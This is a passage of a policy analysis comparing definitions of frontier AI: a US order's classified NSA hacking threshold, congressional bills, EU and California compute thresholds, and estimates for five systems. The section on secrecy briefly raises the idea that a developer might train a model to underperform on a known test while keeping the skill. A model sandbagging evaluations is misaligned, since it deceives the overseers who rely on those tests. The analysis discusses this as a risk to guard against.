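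The designation is also meant to help defenders. The order directed the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA had 30 days to do this, but officials had 60 days to define "covered frontier model", so CISA's deadline could pass up to a month before the definition existed.

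### What happened to the framework

Basic questions were still open in late July, including the review process, what would count as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) that the framework was final, but gave no details. The White House also refused to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It invited technology companies to a meeting about the framework on 4 August.

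After the meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out cheaper open models, which directly affects the definition. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

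On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had not released its framework for testing AI models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers.

Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has produced much of the public evidence about hacking ability, which requires access to the models. If the American framework restricted that access, the public would lose its best substitute for the classified results.

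On 29 September, the White House unveiled a separate order and an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order directed agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.

### Is it really voluntary?

In June 2026, before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

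Export controls restrict what companies can supply to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They don't depend on the NSA's threshold, and the order gives Commerce only a consulting role. The order's ban on mandatory licensing doesn't prevent such controls, because it only limits how officials can interpret one section, and another section preserves each department's existing legal powers.

A company invited to share its next model therefore has to consider what else the government could do. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes a Senate bill requiring approval before release, which would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The order is voluntary, but calling it that is probably misleading about a large developer's position.

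The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai have little reason to show the NSA an unreleased model. American officials can download and test an open-weight model once it is released, as they did with Kimi K3, but by then attackers can download it too. The NSA could still designate such a model, but it would not get the 30 days of early access.

### What a hacking test catches

The best argument for the order's approach is that it measures hacking ability, which is what security officials are worried about, while training compute is only a proxy for it.

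A hacking test could also catch a model like GLM-5.3, which improved without a new pre-training run. However, the order doesn't specify when a developer should have an updated model retested.

If the threshold stays fixed, a dangerous model also remains a frontier model after a better one is released, whereas a relative definition would exclude it.

The reported exemption for lower-cost open models removes some of these advantages. Models too weak to reach the threshold don't need an exemption, and exempting any that can reach it leaves out models the order was meant to cover. Early testing also matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't take them back after release.

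There is a practical case for the exemption. A month's delay or the staff to handle a government review may be too expensive for a small developer that gives its weights away, and most such models are probably harmless. But the government could instead run a quick, free test first and reserve the full review for models that do well. Developers of harmless models would then face little expense or delay, and the decision would still depend on what the model can do.

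A fixed threshold would also cover more models every few months. Open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months in hacking, so if the NSA had set its threshold at the level of the best models in June 2026, open-weight models would probably have started to pass it between October and January. By then the government would be reviewing models that added little to what attackers could already download.

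The NSA could respond by raising the threshold, and the instruction to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process seems to allow that. But if it raised the threshold whenever the leading models improved, the definition would become relative. Since the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is fixed or moving.

### What the threshold has to specify

Even a published threshold for hacking ability would be harder to write than a compute threshold, because officials would have to choose the tasks, the software around the model, and how many tokens and attempts it gets. The same model could fall below the threshold with a small token limit and above it with a larger one.

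Under the order, the NSA assesses "AI models", but attackers use systems, which combine a model with a harness of tools and other software. If the NSA tests a model with simple tools, it may clear one that becomes dangerous in a better harness. If it uses its best harness, the result depends partly on the NSA's own engineering, and a developer without that harness can't predict the result.

Chance matters too. Suppose the rule is that a model must complete a simulated attack in at least 6 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of reaching k successes in n attempts is

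P = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts succeed. A model with a true rate of 50% reaches the threshold about 38% of the time, even though it should be below. A model with a true rate of 70% misses it about 15% of the time.

More attempts would largely fix this. If the rule required 60 successes in 100 attempts, the weaker model would pass only about 3% of the time and the stronger one would fail about 1% of the time. A government could afford this. The AI Security Institute estimates that a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500. Developers cannot tell whether the NSA runs 10 attempts or 100.

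A hacking threshold can still work despite these problems. OpenAI faces the same problems with its own levels and handles some of them with a safety margin. But saying that a model passed the threshold involves a judgement about the test setup as well as a fact about the model, so developers would have good reason to want to see the setup.

### Reasons for secrecy

The order doesn't explain why the benchmarking process has to be classified, but there are good reasons for hiding at least part of it.

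A classified test should stay useful for longer than a public one, because its questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data.

If a designation means a delay, a developer might also train its model to do badly on a known test while keeping the underlying skill. Kaplan raised the same worry about a public limit on perplexity.

The tests themselves could be dangerous. A realistic test of a model's ability to attack a power company might use an unpatched flaw, and the NSA's choice of tasks would show foreign governments which attacks it considers difficult. These risks probably justify keeping the individual tasks classified permanently.

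They are much weaker reasons for hiding everything else. The NSA could describe the threshold in a sentence, as OpenAI does for its Critical level, without releasing any tasks. Developers could plan around that description, and an enemy would learn very little from it.

The American government also publishes the results of hacking tests when it chooses to, as its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did for Kimi K3 in July. CAISI could publish the scores without releasing every detail of how it ran the tests.

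The secrecy is hardest to justify for the framework. The order requires classification only for the benchmarking process. Officials are to design the framework "with AI developers", and the order calls for confidentiality when developers hand over their models. The White House could publish the procedure, including who qualifies for review and how long it takes, without revealing what the NSA tests. It chose not to, although the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI and how people use it, as Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

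Developers can learn something about the secret threshold. A company can ask about its own model before finishing it, and the government may share its assessments "as appropriate". This helps a company that has a model to submit, but does little for one deciding whether to start an expensive project. A developer that submits enough versions of a model could also work out roughly where the threshold lies, since it would learn whether each version was above or below it. Large developers that already have officials' attention are best placed to learn the threshold, which supports Stan's complaint about incumbents.

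### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No expert outside the process could catch a mistake.

The order is less clear about this than the objection implies. It assigns "such a determination" to the Director right after mentioning the threshold, so on a strict reading the Director decides only where the threshold is. Developers then "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether their model has passed it, but the order doesn't name the official who answers. The Federation of American Scientists is probably right in practice, because the order gives nobody else the final decision.

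Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, suggests that the Department of Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) bring in federally funded research centres as outside assessors, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who can do the assessments. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the designation. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

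This would make technical errors easier to catch, but the assessors would be independent mostly of industry. The centres work under Defense contracts, and the NSA belongs to the same department. An assessor that relies on the department for funding may hesitate to tell one of its most powerful agencies that its threshold is wrong. A panel that included assessors from outside the department would be more convincing, though it would be difficult to find people who are independent and have the necessary clearances.

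In December the White House gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Those auditors will examine the companies, not the NSA, so their work doesn't address an objection about the agency.

Liu also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", and she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish some. These criteria may matter more to an ordinary organisation than the threshold does. A rural hospital will never submit a model for testing, but it could benefit from using one early, and it cannot currently tell what would make it eligible.

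### "Cybersecurity" as a reason

Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, warn that "cybersecurity" can become "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices". They were writing about rival bills in Congress that would give different groups power over frontier models. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or halt models. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave such power in private hands. A third would rely on the Department of Commerce and independent auditors, and its supporters argue that AI governance shouldn't be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

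Their warning fits the executive order well. The NSA is well qualified to judge how good a model is at exploiting a browser, which is a technical question. But deciding whether a bank or a water company should get the model first, or how long its developer should wait before selling it, requires deciding whose losses matter most. Once the government describes all of these questions as cybersecurity, it can easily leave them all to the NSA and classify the answers.

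The label also narrows what "frontier" means. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order, although the 2023 policy definition gave biological weapons as one of its main examples. A government can reasonably start with hacking, which is easier to test safely than weapons-making and was the most pressing problem after Mythos Preview, but "cyber-capable model" would be a clearer name for what the order covers.

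### How bills in Congress define their models

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The two bills introduced in July 2026 define the models they cover by the inputs used to build them rather than by their capabilities.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes two tiers of bigger developers with extra duties. A large developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

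A developer has to meet both conditions to count as "large", so a start-up that had spent $3 billion and earned $30 million would not qualify, however good its model was at hacking.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is odd because the same passage requires the Under Secretary to take better algorithms into account. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given level of hacking ability. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations could then hack as well as one that previously needed 1.2 × 10^26, but the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

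The FRONTIER Act's provisions dealing directly with hacking improve on California's law, which covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The bill also counts help in developing a "cyber weapon", if that help isn't publicly available, so it could cover a criminal who used a model to write exploits but chose the targets personally. The harm must still be as great as California's law requires. Theft of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law counts it only if someone was.

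The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, measures scale in dollars. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. To see roughly what that buys, assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second:

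(100,000,000 / 2) × 3,600 × 0.5 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 8.9 × 10^25 operations.

At that price, the threshold would be close to California's. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same money would buy 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The threshold would therefore rise as computing got cheaper, without any vote or regulation.

That threshold might soon change, because Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year. The department would have to consider the technology's capabilities, how developers release model weights, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. Hacking ability could therefore enter the definition later, although the bill doesn't require a test for it.

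The bill covers "systems" and explicitly includes tools that operate autonomously by using AI, so it applies to agents as well as models. But it only covers companies that offer the technology through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only published its weights would probably be exempt. That exemption makes some sense for a kill switch, since a developer can't switch off copies running on other people's computers, but an attacker is most likely to use those copies.

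| Measure | Unit | What brings it under the rule | Role of hacking ability | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Model | Passing a classified threshold of "advanced cyber capabilities" | It is the whole test | The Director of the NSA |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Foundation model | More than 10^26 operations | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but not of a frontier model | The Under Secretary, who can only raise it |
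| AI Kill Switch Act | AI system | More than $100 million of computing power, with $500 million in yearly revenue for the company | A factor when officials update the definitions | Homeland Security, every year |

Later proposals would give officials more power. Hashim and colleagues compare three that would let the government block dangerous models: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. Its definition of "advanced" would therefore matter far more than the threshold in a voluntary scheme, because a developer whose model fell just above the line would have to wait for permission to release it.

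The bills also divide the work differently from the executive order. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to independent organisations, which partly meets Liu's objection. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards, so the government would both set the standards and do the testing. The arrangement at the NSA is similar, but SAFE would put the Department of Commerce in charge.

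SAFE would let CAISI hold companies to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Officials could therefore limit compute when tests are unreliable, or limit hacking ability when a small model turns out to be unexpectedly good at it.

Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models can finish was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months. Any test that officials chose when the bill passed would probably be too easy by the time they first used it.

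## Which systems count as frontier AI under each definition?

The same AI model can count as frontier AI under European Union rules but not under California law, and a security agency may use yet another definition. Five definitions cover most of the range. The Seoul definition covers general-purpose models or systems that match the most advanced ones. The European Union presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while California's law sets its threshold at 10^26. The World Internet Conference definition includes any AI at the frontier of a general or specialised domain. In the United States, a "covered frontier model" must pass a secret threshold of hacking ability.

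Five systems show where these definitions disagree in early December 2026:

- GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading closed model.
- Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model from July 2026.
- Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024.
- Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Cisco's small security model.
- A hypothetical agent that joins an ordinary model, Kimi K2, to program-analysis tools. One such tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what crashes it. Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge built systems of this general kind.

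### How much compute went into each

| System | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Cannot be known |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Undisclosed | Cannot be known, but 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it had as many tokens as Kimi K2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | About 15 trillion, plus security text | About 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
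| Agent built on Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

Llama 3.1 405B is the easy case, because Meta published its figures. *Compute-intensive models*, part of Epoch AI's database, applies the usual formula:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nearly all of the compute used to create the security model went into training its base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Even training on 100 billion tokens of security text would have added only 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP to Cisco's model, less than 1% of the total.

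For Kimi K3, half of the calculation is possible. Kimi's model card gives 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion but no token count. If Moonshot used the 15.5 trillion tokens reported in *Kimi K2*, pre-training took

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

about 3% below the European line. The EU also counts post-training, so a modest amount of reinforcement learning would take the model over. Moonshot probably used more tokens anyway, since it had already trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion in all. To reach California's line, K3 would need about 160 trillion.

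According to the model card, K3's design is also about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2's. If this means that Moonshot can get the same result with about 40% of the compute, then 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP used on K3 is equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP used on K2's design, but a compute threshold doesn't account for this difference.

OpenAI has published neither figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders have no good way to estimate them. One option is to extrapolate from earlier models. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so 21 months of growth at that rate would give GPT-6.2 Astra about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

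But an industry-wide trend is a poor guide to any one model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That would pay for nearly 90 training runs at California's threshold, assuming an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed. Yet Anthropic says that most of its models this year stayed below the threshold. Companies need their chips for other work, above all serving customers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI then had.

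Another option is to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because part of their performance comes from compute used after training. Its mid-2025 count of models above 10^25 FLOP left out 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

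### The verdicts

| System | Seoul wording | EU line | California's line | World Internet Conference | Covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes: it is among the most advanced models | Compute cannot be known, but its capabilities qualify it | Cannot be known: compute undisclosed | Yes: a leading general model | Cannot be known: secret threshold, though it probably passes |
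| Kimi K3 | No: newer models are ahead | Cannot be known: it crosses at 16 trillion tokens, so probably yes | Cannot be known, but very unlikely | Doubtful: no longer even Moonshot's best model | Cannot be known: secret threshold, and a reported exemption may apply |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No: long overtaken | Yes: 3.8 times the line, unless Meta rebuts the presumption | No: 38% of the line | No: leads in no domain | Cannot be known, but very unlikely |
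| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | No: far behind the best general models | No: 7% of the line | No: 0.7% of the line | Arguable: it led on a security test in 2025 | Cannot be known, but very unlikely |
| Agent built on Kimi K2 | No: not general-purpose | No: its model is at 30% of the line, and tools add nothing | No: its model is at 3% of the line | Depends on how one reads the definition | Cannot be known for its model; the order doesn't assess agents |

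None of the five systems gets a clear yes in every column, although GPT-6.2 Astra would if OpenAI published its compute and the NSA published its threshold. For now, a developer or a hospital can learn nothing from the last column.

Kimi K3's "no" under the Seoul wording depends on the date. In July, Moonshot compared K3 with leading American models on nine coding tests, and K3 came first on two. The Information reported that K3 also topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. That same month, K3 produced no full exploits in the British and American government tests. The Seoul wording doesn't specify which capabilities have to match, so a coding company could reasonably have called K3 frontier AI that month, and a browser's security team could reasonably have disagreed.

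### An old, large model

Llama 3.1 405B counts as frontier AI only under the European threshold. If including it is a mistake, the burden falls on Meta, which would take on the systemic-risk duties. Few attackers would now choose the model, because anyone willing to run 405 billion parameters can download a much better one.

The burden on Meta should be small, though. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, a developer can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. The European Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time of notification, so if Meta notified it about Llama 3.1 405B today, Meta could probably show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

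California offers no such procedure, and its threshold will cover more old models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The range for 2027 was 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment, and Anthropic's smaller training runs suggest that the true number may be towards the low end. The number can only rise, because models that cross the threshold stay above it.

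Excluding older models is a worse mistake when those models are dangerous. The Seoul wording now excludes Kimi K3, like Llama, but K3 has completed an attack on a simulated company network, and anyone can still run it. If a rural hospital with unpatched servers stopped preparing for K3 because newer models had overtaken it, the hospital would suffer the consequences, not K3's developer, Moonshot.

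In its own research, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was in the top five by training compute when its developer released it. On Epoch's estimates, Llama 3.1 405B qualified, since only Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had clearly used more compute by July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B will keep the label even if it comes to look weak beside later models. This definition is sensible for studying trends in compute, but it would be a strange basis for a warning because it depends only on how a model's training compute ranked at release.

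### A small, specialised model

Only the World Internet Conference's definition could plausibly include Cisco's model. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat every other model tested on CTIBench-RCM, including Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 62%. The benchmark tests whether a model can match the description of a vulnerability to the type of weakness behind it.

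Whether this makes it a frontier model depends on how narrow a "domain" can be. On CyberMetric-500, a broader test of security knowledge, Llama 3.1 70B scored 93%, and Weerawardhena and colleagues claim only that their model is competitive. They also compared it with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models at the time, rather than the company's best. A model could also lead a narrow domain by memorizing test questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched other public training datasets for leaked questions and found that one contained most of CTIBench-RCM.

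Including Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct would therefore burden Cisco without much cause, since the model answers analysts' questions, and good answers help defenders at least as much as attackers. It would also be excluded in effect under European law, where the threshold for modified models is a third of the original model's training compute, here 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on 100 billion tokens of security text, a generous estimate, would use 2% of that.

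A compute threshold treats DeepHat, a seven-billion-parameter model in the Cisco comparison, the same way as Cisco's assistant, though the two are very different. Weerawardhena and colleagues describe DeepHat as intentionally uncensored and optimised for offensive work, including exploit development. It scored 66% on CTIBench-RCM, but that benchmark measures knowledge, so the score is no evidence that DeepHat can break into anything. If a model of that size did become very good at writing exploits, neither the European nor the Californian threshold would distinguish it from Cisco's assistant, and defenders would get no warning from either.

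Telling the two models apart requires testing them. The American threshold is the only one of the five definitions based on such a test, and it works only if the NSA examines small models that nobody submits. Woodward and Rogoyski exclude specialised security AI from "frontier" and reserve the word for "the largest and most capable" general systems, partly because those are improving fastest in tests of cyberattack ability. That is a fair way to set priorities for 2026, but it would be a poor one if a specialised model caught up.

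### An agent whose model does not qualify

The hypothetical agent's abilities differ from its model's more than a list of models would suggest. The fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, Kimi K2 reads the crash report and proposes a cause and a repair, and another tool runs the repaired program to check whether it still crashes. The tools reject many of the model's wrong guesses, so the agent can be reliable even when the model is not. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* recommends combining AI with program analysis in this way to build better defences.

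None of this changes the compute figure. If the agent processed a billion tokens while searching a large program, it would use 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, at 2 operations per active parameter per token. That is about 0.002% of the compute Moonshot used to train K2, so the total would barely change even if a law also counted the compute used to run the model.

The Seoul wording includes "systems" but excludes this agent, because an agent that only finds and repairs flaws isn't general-purpose. The World Internet Conference's definition includes it only if tools and permissions can make a system frontier AI when the underlying model isn't.

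If an attacker builds such an agent with Kimi K2, a water company that planned around a list of frontier models could be unprepared, because Kimi K2 isn't on the list. But there is no obvious developer to regulate. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K2, can't know what people attach to the model after downloading it, and it would be unreasonable to hold the company responsible for every combination.

Regulating whoever builds the agent has a different drawback: a rule covering all such agents would first burden people who do defensive work openly, while criminal groups would ignore it. The AI Cyber Challenge teams, for example, built their systems to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them. The rule could burden these teams without cause as developers and leave them worse off as defenders.

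### Distillation

A company can also use distillation to produce a capable model that stays below a compute threshold. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. The student learns a particular skill much faster from the parent's finished answers and worked solutions than from ordinary web pages.

The amounts of data involved are tiny by the standards of pre-training. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare reported. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens. Training a model of Kimi K3's size on all of them once would take

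6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP,

or a tenth of one percent of the European threshold. For an eight-billion-parameter student it would take less than 10^21. The student's skills might change a great deal while its compute stayed practically the same.

American officials think distillation is happening on a large scale. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. That April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, Axios reported. The word "appear"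 matters because a distilled model can copy the original's answers to common test questions and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

Distillation probably doesn't explain most of Kimi K3's capabilities. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that distillation clearly contributed but was far from the only factor, and points to the model's size. That account seems more likely, though nobody outside Moonshot can measure how much distillation contributed.

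Adding the parent model's training compute to the student's would put small but capable students above the compute threshold. It would also do so for almost any product trained on a leading model's answers, including a bank's customer service assistant. The Commission's decision to exempt the parent's compute spares the developers of such products a pointless burden, but it also means that defenders may not be told about a small student that has learned to write exploits.

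The Seoul wording excludes most distilled models for a different reason: they are usually less capable than the models they were distilled from. A direct test of hacking ability avoids both problems because the tester doesn't need to know where the skill came from. But the American scheme reportedly exempts cheaper open models, and many distilled models are released in that form.
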